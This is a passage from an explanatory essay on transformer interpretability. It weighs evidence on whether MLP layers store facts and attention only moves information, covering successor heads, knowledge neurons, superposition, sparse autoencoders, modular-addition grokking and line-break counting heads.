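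A head could do this with one outer product for each pair, but Gould and colleagues found a more compact mechanism in Pythia-1.4B. The output of the first MLP contained features for the last digit of a token's position in its list. One feature was present for "2", "32", "172", "February" and "second". When they gave the head only this feature, it promoted numbers ending in 3. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, to recover the last digit of numbers. Without further training, it gave the right digit for 94 of 102 tokens from the other lists, such as months and letters.

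So the head seems to apply one rule, "add one", to a code that many lists share. This is evidence against the claim that attention only moves information, because the head's output differs from its input. It is weaker evidence that heads store facts, because a general rule is not a fact triple and the first MLP supplies the code the rule works on.

A successor head may also play only a small part in finding the next item in a sequence. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) studied how GPT-2 Small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months scattered through short sentences. They measured how much higher the model scored the next item than the latest one. Removing a head in layer 9 that attends to the latest item reduced this difference by 28% to 43%, depending on the type of sequence. Removing the MLP in the same layer reduced it by more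 than 90%. Lan and colleagues suggest that the head mainly draws attention to the latest item and that the MLP is mainly responsible for finding the next one.

The heads that matter also differ between models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested three models, each with about a billion active parameters, on continuing sequences of five items. Successor heads should attend to the latest item, so Xu removed the five heads in each model that did this most strongly.

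- In Pythia 1B, accuracy fell by 38 percentage points. The top-ranked head turned out to attend mostly to the item before the latest one.
- In OLMo 1B, accuracy fell by 81 points, but all five heads were in the first layer, where removing five random heads already cost 58 points on average.
- In OLMoE 1B-7B, accuracy fell by only 2 points. Removing a group of heads that attend to the previous token cost 58 points.

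These results show that an attention pattern is a poor guide to which heads a model uses to continue a list. They don't refute Gould and colleagues, who identified successor heads by their OV matrices. Xu did not examine those matrices, so the experiment provides little evidence about what the heads store.

### Answers as sums

A head that turns "France" into "Paris" may also promote "Paris" when the prompt asks about the country's language, as the toy model's head would after "France cheese". *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) found that real heads have this problem and that the model solves it by adding up the outputs of different heads. The experiments mainly used Pythia-2.8B and a small set of handwritten facts, with prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of".

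A head's output is a sum over the positions it reads, so they could split its direct effect on the right answer into a share from the subject and a share from the relation. This gave three types of head:

- Subject heads get over ten times as much of their effect from the subject as from the relation. They promote properties of the subject whatever the prompt asks. For Michael Jordan, one still promoted "basketball" when the prompt asked for his country.
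- Relation heads get over ten times as much of their effect from the relation. They promote many answers of the right type, such as a range of countries, and the subject makes little difference to which ones.
- Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation.

The MLP layers at the last position also promote answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one. In an invented example, a subject head adds 2 points each to "Rome" and "Italy", and a relation head adds 2 points each to "Italy" and "Spain". Neither head singles out the answer, but "Italy" has the highest total, with 4 points.

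In the three-step description of recall, attention picks out the right property of the subject. Chughtai and colleagues add that some heads don't select according to the question. One subject head promoted basketball but no other sport, while another promoted countries, currencies and cities together. They attribute this narrowness to the low rank of the OV matrix, which lets a head read and write only a small part of the residual stream.

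At the last position, attention contributes the subject-specific part of the answer, while the MLPs there contribute only the category. The fact could still come from MLPs at the subject's position. Chughtai and colleagues themselves describe subject heads as reading from a representation that earlier MLPs have enriched.

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify which of five relations, such as "child" or "constellation", a model was about to complete. They tested three Llama 3 models and one Qwen3 model, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Probes on the separate outputs of the attention heads were about 90% to 91% accurate, compared with 75% to 87% for probes on the full attention state and 80% to 86% for probes on the full MLP state. When the probes were given only what each head took from the subject's last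 token, accuracy fell to about 65%.

Head outputs therefore contain a lot of information about the relation, much of it from words other than the subject. But information that the model is about to name someone's child doesn't identify the child. Popovič and Färber also caution that their analysis explains the probe's decisions rather than the model's computation. Their results are compatible both with heads that store facts and with heads that only move information.

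### Storing or decoding

Defenders of the separate-roles account can reply that all these heads are decoders. The properties that early MLPs add to the stream at "France" might include an internal code for "its capital is Paris". A head could turn this code into the word "Paris" without storing any information about France.

We could tell whether a head stores facts or decodes them by changing a fact. Suppose France moved its capital to Lyon and the model learned this through further training. If the MLPs store capitals and the head decodes them, changing the MLP weights would be enough to make the unchanged head output "Lyon". If the head stores capitals, its OV matrix would have to change. Inspecting the matrix alone may not show which is true, because a decoder can also be a sum of outer products, with internal codes in place of countries.

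This reply is a good answer to the evidence from subject heads in Pythia-2.8B. Chughtai and colleagues tested these heads on enriched subject representations and compared the heads to linear decoders that other researchers had trained to extract facts from such representations. The subject heads therefore show that attention selects and translates information as well as moving it, but not that it stores facts.

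MAPS is harder to dismiss because its table starts from a token's embedding, so the middle MLPs can't explain a high score. In five of the six models, however, the embedding first passes through the first MLP, which might already turn "France" into a code for Paris that the head then decodes. For these models, the scores show that the first MLP and the head together link countries to capitals, but not how much each contributes. The same objection applies to successor heads, where the first MLP has been shown to supply part of the mechanism.

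Elhelo and Geva's result for Llama-3.1 70B holds up best. They skipped the first MLP in this model because doing so gave better results, so the path from "France" to "Paris" contains only the embedding, the OV matrix and the unembedding. One head still had the right capital among its top 25 tokens for 87% of the 45 countries tested. The scores from the weights also correlated with the heads' behaviour on prompts at 0.88, and removing the high-scoring heads cut accuracy from 0.84 to 0.29.

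The removal test can't separate what the head adds from what it decodes, because the head reads the enriched stream when the model runs. The embedding of "France" might also already contain information about Paris, in which case the head would be decoding the embedding. But the link would then still exist outside the MLPs, so the claim that MLPs store all the facts would still be wrong.

The decoding reply would also be weaker if attention recalled facts before most MLPs had acted, as one comparison of model families reported for Qwen models. Finding links for a few dozen capitals in attention weights does not undermine the weaker claim that MLPs hold most facts. To undermine it, researchers would have to find similar links for the many less common facts that models know, and the poor results for products and companies in the Llama models make that seem less likely.

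## The case that facts are spread across many neurons and layers

Another objection concerns the memory cell. In the toy model, a single neuron links France to Paris, but trained models may spread each fact over many neurons and use each neuron for many facts. The main reason to expect this is superposition.

### More features than neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "the text is about France". Researchers often assume that each feature has its own direction in a layer's activations. A layer with 1,000 neurons can have at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small ReLU networks, but warned that it was very unclear which results would carry over to real models.

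*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates superposition with three colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue are arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. Each colour's score is the dot product of its arrow with the sum of the arrows present, passed through a ReLU. If only red is present, red scores 1, and the other two get −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero. If red and green are both present, each scores only 0.5. If all three are present, the arrows cancel out and every score is zero. Superposition therefore works best for sparse features, which rarely occur together. Facts fit that description well, since most of the facts a model stores are irrelevant to a sentence about France, for example.

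When features outnumber neurons, some neurons have to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several features. But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two features at right angles could each lie halfway between the directions of two neurons, and both neurons would then respond to both features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, gives a better measure of superposition, which is the number of features one can read back per dimension.

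### Ten neurons and 120 codes

Suppose a layer has ten neurons and represents each fact by activating three of them. There are 120 ways to choose three neurons from ten, so the layer has 120 possible codes, compared with ten if each fact had its own neuron. Each neuron is part of 36 codes, because there are 36 ways to choose the other two neurons from the remaining nine. Removing one neuron therefore removes a third of the code for each of 36 facts, but doesn't completely erase any of them.

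Storing more facts in the same neurons makes each fact easier to lose when a neuron is damaged. Suppose the code for France's capital is neurons 1, 2 and 3, and neuron 3 is gone. If all 120 codes are in use, seven others also contain neurons 1 and 2, so the remaining signal fits all eight equally well. If the model uses only 13 codes, chosen so that no two share more than one neuron, France's code is still the best match.

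The codes also become ambiguous if the model recalls several facts at once. Two facts with no neurons in common activate six neurons, which match 20 different three-neuron codes. Having 120 codes also doesn't mean the layer can store 120 facts. The output for each fact is a sum of three of the same ten value vectors, so the layer could not link the 120 codes to 120 arbitrary answers.

### Three ways to be spread out

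The claim that facts are spread out combines three claims:

- A fact uses many neurons.
- A neuron serves many facts.
- A fact spans several layers.

Any of these could be true without the others. A model could store France's capital in 50 neurons that do nothing else, which would be a distributed representation without superposition. As *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) explains, superposition is only one type of distributed representation. A neuron that promotes "euro" for every country in the eurozone would serve many facts, even if each fact needed only that neuron. And a fact could span several layers with only two neurons, one that recognises a name and a later one that supplies a property.

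### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) carried out the best-known search for the neurons behind individual facts, in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT-base, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks and has about 37,000 MLP neurons. For the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, one prompt was "The capital of Ireland is ___". To score a neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up how strongly the probability of the right answer responded at each step. They kept the neurons with at least a fifth of the highest score, then discarded those that did not recur across most rewordings of the prompt.

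Dai and colleagues identified an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact in BERT, mostly in the top layers. This average is weak evidence of how widely facts are spread across the model, because they adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average was between two and five.

The knowledge neurons did influence the answer. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for their high activation changed it by less than 2%. The knowledge neurons also responded more strongly to web texts that mentioned both the subject and the object than to texts chosen only for mentioning the subject.

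But about 70% of the probability survived when these neurons were turned off, so they cannot be the only source of the answer, even if other parts of the model compensated for the loss. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations. Some of the neurons may therefore represent the general topic of capitals rather than anything about Ireland. Dai and colleagues searched only MLP neurons, so their results can't show that attention stores no facts.

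### The same search finds grammar

*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, the search found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". It found the plural neuron for every noun tested with "these" or "those". Both neurons were in the upper layers, like the neurons for facts.

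Setting the plural neuron to zero also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely. It had the same effect on "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but often comes before plural nouns. The neuron therefore seems to track which words often occur together, rather than a rule of grammar. The effect was also usually too small to change the model's choice between the right and the wrong form. Switching off the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of these choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 2% to 48% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

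Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, the editing method from Meng and colleagues. After they changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. They concluded that MLPs store "token expression patterns" and that these do not count as knowledge, because someone who knows a fact can also apply it in reverse and when it is reworded.

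This is a good argument against calling MLPs "knowledge", but a weaker one against calling them "memory". A phone book sorted by name is a memory, even though correcting one person's entry does not help anyone who searches by number. If "Canada" and "Rome" match different keys, changing the value for one should not affect the other, and the same is true of "toothache" and "tooth pain".

The grammar result is a stronger objection to the evidence from knowledge neurons. If the search finds a few influential neurons for almost any regular prediction, finding some for a fact does not show that those neurons store the fact.

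### From athletes to sports

In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind led by Neel Nanda tried to work out how the neurons of Pythia 2.8B look up which sport an athlete plays. They used athletes with two-token names, such as Michael Jordan, and three sports: baseball, basketball and American football. They isolated five consecutive MLP layers that receive the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. From this sum, the layers produced the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

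To do this, the layers must respond to the combination of first name and surname, because adding up evidence from each name separately isn't enough. If a linear function scores names for basketball, its scores for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" have the same sum as its scores for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan", although only the first two are famous players. A single neuron can respond to the combination. If "Michael" and "Jordan" each add 1 to its input and a bias subtracts 1, then after a ReLU the activation is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith.

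The simplest hypothesis was that many such neurons work side by side, each recognising certain athletes and adding everything the model knows about them. The team found three results that contradict it:

- Cutting the connections between the five layers made the model worse, so later layers build on what earlier ones compute.
- For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not those that mattered for another. Only two facts, both about years, showed a moderate correlation.
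- Many of the neurons that directly affected the answer were not combining the names themselves. In the median case, only 23% of a neuron's extra response to the full name came from its own non-linearity, and the rest came from earlier layers.

The team's second hypothesis was that early layers turn each full name into an arbitrary code, unlike the code for any other name, and later layers look up that code. If so, a linear probe should be unable to read the sport from the early layers. Instead, the probe's accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The early layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which a purely arbitrary code would not explain. But on a scale from keeping the simple sum of two names (0%) to losing it completely (100%), most of the MLP outputs were at 60% to 70%, so the hypothesis may be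 partly right.

Some neurons did have a recognisable role. One in layer 5 responded more to baseball players than to other athletes, and replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.17 to 0.28. Part of its effect was to amplify baseball information already in the residual stream. It also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links", so it probably did not represent baseball alone.

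The Google DeepMind team considered the ambitious version of the project mostly a failure. They knew what the five layers computed but couldn't explain how the neurons computed it. There may be no neat explanation, because a person's name gives almost no clue to which sport they play, and memorising unrelated pairs requires no intermediate steps that a person would recognise.

The results support all three claims about how facts are spread out. They also support the separate-roles account, because the MLPs mapped names to sports without any attention layers in between. This support is limited because the vectors for the names may already contain hints about the sport, and with only three options, a guess is often right.

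### Removing weights instead of neurons

If neurons are too coarse for finding a fact, individual weights might work better. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) trained masks to remove as few of a model's weights as possible while suppressing a small set of target triples and preserving other triples and the model's general ability to predict text. They tested four GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and applied the masks only to the upper half of the layers. Each target set had 11 to 40 triples, mostly general knowledge such as (cafe, is a, restaurant).

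Bayazit and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the right word. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to choosing among 100 equally likely words. These are the average changes for seven target sets in GPT-2 Small:

| What they removed | Target triples | Other triples | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% of weights, chosen by the mask | +591 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
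| 1.4% of weights, at random | +24 | +15 | +2 |
| 4.7%, as whole neurons chosen by the mask | +716 | +22 | +4 |
| 4.7%, as whole neurons at random | +24 | +8 | +8 |

The chosen weights were specific to the target triples, but removing the chosen neurons damaged other triples more than removing random neurons did. Bayazit and colleagues suspect the cause is superposition, where one neuron is used for many facts, so removing it would damage all of them.

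The masks are sparse only relative to the size of the model. The upper half of GPT-2 Small has about 42 million weights that a mask could remove, so removing 1.4% of them means removing about 600,000 weights for fewer than 20 triples. The model also gave these triples low probability before masking, with an average perplexity of 162.

Repeating the search from a different random starting point produced a mask that shared only 3% to 4% of its weights with the first. In a test on three target sets, removing one mask raised the perplexity of the target triples by 379 on average, while removing three masks for the same triples at once raised it by 1,984. The model might store each triple several times, or there might be many places to block the answer. The method can't distinguish these explanations because it trains masks to suppress an answer, not to find where the model stores it.

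The same problem affects a result that seems to favour attention. The weight masks were denser in attention layers than in MLPs, often in particular heads. These heads might store the triples, or they might carry facts stored elsewhere. In the three-step description of recall, attention in the upper layers passes the subject's properties to the last token, so removing weights there could stop a fact from reaching that token.

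### A memory without cells

Defenders of the separate-roles account can reply, as Beckmann does, that a distributed memory is still a memory. *MLPs are Hebbians* supports this by showing how to rewrite an MLP as a sum of outer products between keys and values, like the OV matrix with twenty capitals, if the input first goes through a non-linear transformation. The keys and values are then directions, and each neuron contributes a little to many of them. A fact that depends on several consecutive MLP layers can also still be stored entirely in the MLPs.

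This reply fits the results so far. But any matrix can be written as a sum of outer products, usually in many different ways, so writing a matrix in this form is not evidence that it stores facts. Researchers would have to find the directions that the model uses and show that changing one of them changes one fact.

### Looking for better units than neurons

The sparse autoencoder is the most common tool for finding such directions. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands. A related tool, the transcoder, learns to imitate the whole MLP with a sparser set of units. If superposition makes neurons hard to interpret, the features these tools find should be much easier.

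Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, found only a small difference. In one test, a language model described what activates a feature and then used its description to predict when the feature would be active in new texts. In another, one of the researchers looked at 50 features of each kind, without knowing their origin, and judged whether they had a clear pattern. These are the results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

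| Unit | Score of the automatic descriptions | Features with a clear pattern, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.71 | 14 |
| Neurons, counting only the ten most active | 0.77 | 18 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.78 | 15 |
| Transcoder features | 0.79 | 27 |
| Neurons in an untrained network | 0.68 | not tested |

The annotator found no clear pattern in 36 of the 50 neurons or in 35 of the 50 autoencoder features. That neurons are "nearly as interpretable" as these features is therefore weak evidence that single neurons act as memory cells. The automatic scores are also hard to interpret, since even an untrained network, which has learned no facts, scored 0.68.

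Ye and colleagues got worse results on the test most closely related to fact storage. They checked whether changing the chosen features could alter one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's capital, without altering others, such as its continent. In the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, changing neurons altered the target attribute about 1% of the time, and changing autoencoder features did so even less often, so neither method let them control individual facts.

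Single neurons appear more useful in later layers. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many of their features closely matched a single neuron. These features accounted for about half or more of all feature activity in late layers but were much rarer in early layers. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features when only their strongest activations counted, but less interpretable across their full range of activations.

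Neurons were particularly bad at recognising two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the best neuron and the best transcoder feature for each of 1,500 phrases and checked whether the text that activated it most contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. In one newer model, which has many more neurons because it divides its MLPs into separate experts, the figure for neurons was 20.1%. This matters for facts because a model has to combine two words to recognise "Michael Jordan". It does much of this combining in early layers, where single neurons seem to be the least useful units.

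Small groups of neurons may be more useful to study than single ones. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 460,000 MLP neurons were enough for it to match verbs to their subjects almost as well as with all of them. In a task that required finding the capital of the state a city is in, small groups of neurons seemed to represent the step from city to state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer. Arora and colleagues picked these neurons for their effect on particular prompts, so the results do not show that the neurons are used only for those facts. Still, facts may be spread across few enough neurons for researchers to find the ones that matter for a given answer.

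### The cell and the layer

Superposition is a serious problem for the idea that a single neuron stores a single fact. None of these experiments found a neuron that holds only one fact, and those designed to find one mostly found groups of neurons that also have other functions. A few common facts might still have their own neurons, but the claim that MLPs store facts while attention only moves information can't depend on that.

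The claim that MLP layers hold most facts still stands if each fact is spread across many neurons, because the best evidence for it doesn't depend on how many neurons are involved. When Geva and colleagues removed early MLP outputs, most subject attributes disappeared from the residual stream. Superposition doesn't favor attention as the place where facts are stored, since both MLPs and OV matrices can store facts in overlapping directions.

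The claim that a fact spans several layers changes the account more than the claim that it spans many neurons, because a memory that needs several steps to produce an answer is harder to distinguish from a calculation. Meng and colleagues treat a single MLP matrix as the memory, but in the athlete experiment, later MLPs built on the results of earlier ones.

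## The case that both kinds of layer calculate

Whether or not recalling a fact counts as a calculation, some tasks clearly require one, and researchers have worked out in detail how models do a few of them. MLPs could store facts and also do arithmetic, so finding an MLP that calculates doesn't refute the first half of the separate-roles account. But if an attention head calculates, then attention doesn't only move information, and the second half is false.

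### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition starts again from zero at a fixed number, as on a clock. Eight hours after 7 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, because 7 + 8 − 12 = 3. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. It had one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. The model first memorised these sums and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

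A table of memorised sums can't supply a sum that isn't in it, so the model must have learned a method. Nanda and colleagues worked it out from the weights. On a 12-hour clock, it would add 7 and 8 like this:

1. The embedding represents each number as an angle, in the form of a cosine and a sine. With 30° per hour, 7 becomes 210°, or (−0.87, −0.5), and 8 becomes 240°, or (−0.5, −0.87).
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these numbers to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle. The cosine is cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0. The sine is sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. An angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which stands for 3.
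3. The output weights compare this angle with the angle of every possible answer. The score of an answer is the cosine of the difference, so 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

The neighbours score nearly as high as the correct answer, and with 113 numbers on the circle they would score 0.998. The trained model therefore repeats the calculation with five step sizes and adds up the scores. If we repeat the clock example with 150° per hour, 3 scores 1 again, but 2 and 4 score −0.87. Adding the scores from both step sizes gives 3 a total of 2, its neighbours about 0, and every other number at most 1.

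Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the activations of 433 neurons with simple formulas made of sines and cosines, which raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. The explanation also implies that the model needs just ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each step size. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while removing them made the model worse than random guessing.

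Two of the model's four attention heads did some of the multiplying, approximately computing products of sines and cosines. A head can do this because it multiplies the vector it reads by an attention weight. If the weight depends on one input number and the vector on the other, the output contains a product of the two. So attention does more than move information in this model. But the model learned only modular addition, and its method isn't the only one for that task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes earlier work in which models learned a different algorithm, nicknamed "pizza", or ran several algorithms in parallel.

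### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Language models trained on ordinary text seem to do arithmetic more messily. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, gave prompts such as "226 − 68 =" to two Llama 3 models, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a few attention heads each copied a number or the operator to the last position. A linear probe could read the answer only at that position, and only from layer 16 onwards, where the important components were all MLPs. This is the division of labour that the separate-roles account describes for facts.

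The MLPs produced the answer with about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total. Many of these neurons responded to a recognisable pattern in the numbers. One responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its value vector promoted the numbers in that range. Others responded when one of the numbers was even or fell within a certain range. No neuron has to identify the answer on its own. For example, if one neuron added a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number ending in 8, and a third to every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, only 158 would get all three points.

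Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums the rule applied to, and usually fell less on other sums. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and place it between an algorithm and memorisation. The model has memorised the rules, but each rule covers many sums, including sums that may never have appeared in the training data.

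Detecting a pattern can be part of the calculation. If the stream contains the approximate size of both numbers, a key that gives the first a positive weight and the second a negative one subtracts them, because the dot product x·k is their difference. Saying that this key "detects results around 165" is correct but leaves out the subtraction.

These results may not hold for models that process numbers one digit at a time, as Nikankin and colleagues point out. The four models treat a number such as 226 as a single token.

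### Neurons that promote no particular word

Geva and colleagues conjectured that a neuron's value vector represents the tokens likely to follow. Some last-layer neurons don't fit this description, because their value vectors are unusually large but favour hardly any token over another. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) called them entropy neurons, entropy being a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explained how they work.

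The explanation depends on normalisation, which the formulas so far have left out. Before the unembedding, a model rescales the stream to a standard size. Some models do this by dividing each number by the root mean square of all the numbers. In the toy model, the final stream is (0, 1.5, 1, 3) and its root mean square is 1.75, so the score of "Paris" falls from 3 to 1.71, and its probability is 97%. If we add a neuron that writes 6 into the first coordinate, which the unembedding ignores, the root mean square rises to 3.47. The score of "Paris" then falls to 0.86 and its probability to 85%, though it is still the top answer.

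Stolfo and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small by fixing six entropy neurons at their average activation, once with normal rescaling and once with the rescaling factor held constant. The neurons had much less effect on the loss when the factor was held constant. Holding it constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The entropy neurons wrote almost entirely into about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions, which the unembedding maps almost to zero. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in the Pythia, Phi, Gemma and Llama families, in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

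One of these neurons becomes active when a text repeats itself and induction heads lead the model to give one next token a very high probability. Holding the neuron at its usual level on such text reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. On other text, the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model's prediction was right but prevented large losses when the model gave a high probability to a wrong token.

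Other neurons seem to adjust a prediction. Stolfo and colleagues describe some that shift the score of every token according to how common it is. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons at the very end of GPT-2 Medium that lower the scores of a group of related tokens, such as years. These neurons were active far more often when the next token was in that group, so if they were memories of what comes next, they would be storing the wrong answer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such a neuron becomes active when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many of them together produce a better estimate. This also corrects the 2022 account, in which MLPs worked mainly by promoting tokens.

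All this shows that MLPs do more than recall, but we can infer little from it about how much they recall. These neurons are mostly in the last layers, while the best evidence for fact storage comes from MLPs in the early and middle layers.

### Idle heads and the neurons that switch them off

A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to pass on still has to attend to something. In many models, such heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text, called an attention sink. Reading this token adds very little to the stream. Gurnee and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Medium, the median head's output for the first token was 19.4 times smaller than its average output for other tokens. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also found that the vectors heads read from the first token are unusually small. In *Why do LLMs attend to the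 first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue that models learn to do this to avoid over-mixing, in which information from different positions blends together too much.

Idle heads are a weak objection to the separate-roles account, since a head that is sometimes idle could still do nothing but move information when it is active. They matter mainly to people who interpret attention patterns, because a head can have a large attention weight and still move little information.

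The neurons that make heads idle are a more serious problem for the idea of separate roles. Suppose a head at "capital" gives "France" a score of 2 and the first token a score of 0. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the head mostly reads "France". Then an MLP neuron in an earlier layer adds a vector to the stream at "capital", which causes the head's QK part to raise the first token's score to 5. The weight on "France" drops to 0.05, and the head passes on almost nothing.

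Gurnee and colleagues looked for such neurons in GPT-2 Medium by checking which value vectors would raise a head's score for the first token. They took the best candidate in layer 4 for one head in layer 5 and deleted the neuron's contribution only from that head's input. The head attended less to the first token and its output grew. The neuron therefore controlled how much information the head moved, which makes it part of the routing. They showed this for only a handful of neurons, so it is unclear how much of a model's routing depends on MLPs in this way.

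### Heads that measure a line

The best evidence that attention calculates in a large language model comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, and its input doesn't state the line width. In one example, the lines are up to 50 characters wide, the current line has 42, and the next word would be "aluminum". With the space before it and the full stop after it, the word needs ten characters, so the model should start a new line.

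To do this, the model needs a count of the characters already in the line, which several heads in the first layer estimate together. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends to the last line break, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output is roughly the number of tokens times four, the average number of characters per token, with a correction if the tokens are longer or shorter than usual. Five such heads accounted for 93% of the variation in the character count, and 11 heads across two layers for 97%. Attention to the line break resembles an idle head's attention to the first token, but here it helps the model count.

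Other heads compare the count with the line width. In a simplified version, each number is an arrow on a circle and each character adds 2°, so a count of 42 is at 84° and a width of 50 is at 100°. The QK part turns the count's arrow by 16° and then takes the dot product of the two arrows. The dot product is largest when exactly eight characters remain, whatever the line width, and the head then attends strongly to the previous line break. The real model uses a winding curve in about six dimensions instead of a circle. It also needs several of these heads with different offsets, because one of them gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters.

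Gurnee and colleagues tested this by replacing the model's representation of the current count with the average representation of a different count. This changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the dimensions that represent the count had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

The comparison affects the head's output as well as where it reads. The output varies with the number of characters left, and later layers use that number to determine whether the next word fits. The model gets the number by comparing two others, which is a calculation even if it happens in the QK part. A defender of the separate-roles account could say that choosing where to read is part of moving information, but that would not cover this calculation. The heads that estimate the count are even harder to describe as movers, since they multiply and add.

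It is less clear how general the mechanism is. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compared open models and found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model breaks lines. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeated part of Anthropic's study on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and reported a result that contradicts the original.

### Negative copying and heads with two functions

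*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 Small that does the opposite of an induction head. If earlier layers favour a token that already appears in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's score. For instance, if the model is about to repeat "London" from earlier in a sentence, the head makes the repetition less likely. The head has to compare the model's current prediction with the text, so it does more than fetch a word. But lowering the score of the token it reads is just copying with a minus sign, so this head is a milder exception than the line-break heads.

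A single head can also calculate and copy at the same time. Some texts separate lines with a blank line or a vertical bar instead of a line break. The line-break heads can handle these too, because their QK part compares the count with the width while their OV matrix copies the type of separator. Gurnee and colleagues mention this only briefly. A head labelled a "mover" because it copies something may therefore also calculate. Removing the head would disturb both functions, and an experiment that measures only one would miss the other.

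### Is everything a lookup?

Supporters of the memory description reply that the calculations in these examples can also be written as soft lookups. But any MLP can be written that way, even an untrained one, so this isn't evidence of memory.

The reply is also too broad, because an attention head returns a weighted mix of values too. If a soft lookup counts as memory, then attention is memory, and the description no longer distinguishes the two kinds of layer.

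It is better to judge the description by whether it predicts what a model does with new inputs. In modular addition, a model that had only stored a table of its training sums would fail on the other 70%. The model did fail on them early in training but later got them right, although the MLP formula was the same throughout. Nanda and colleagues tracked the change by removing the five step sizes from the model's output at regular intervals and measuring the loss on the training sums. At first, the model got these sums right without the step sizes, because it had memorised the answers. Later it depended increasingly on the step sizes, and training then removed the memorised sums from the weights. One could still call each neuron a key that detects a wave-like pattern, but one would use the trigonometry to predict the answers to new sums.

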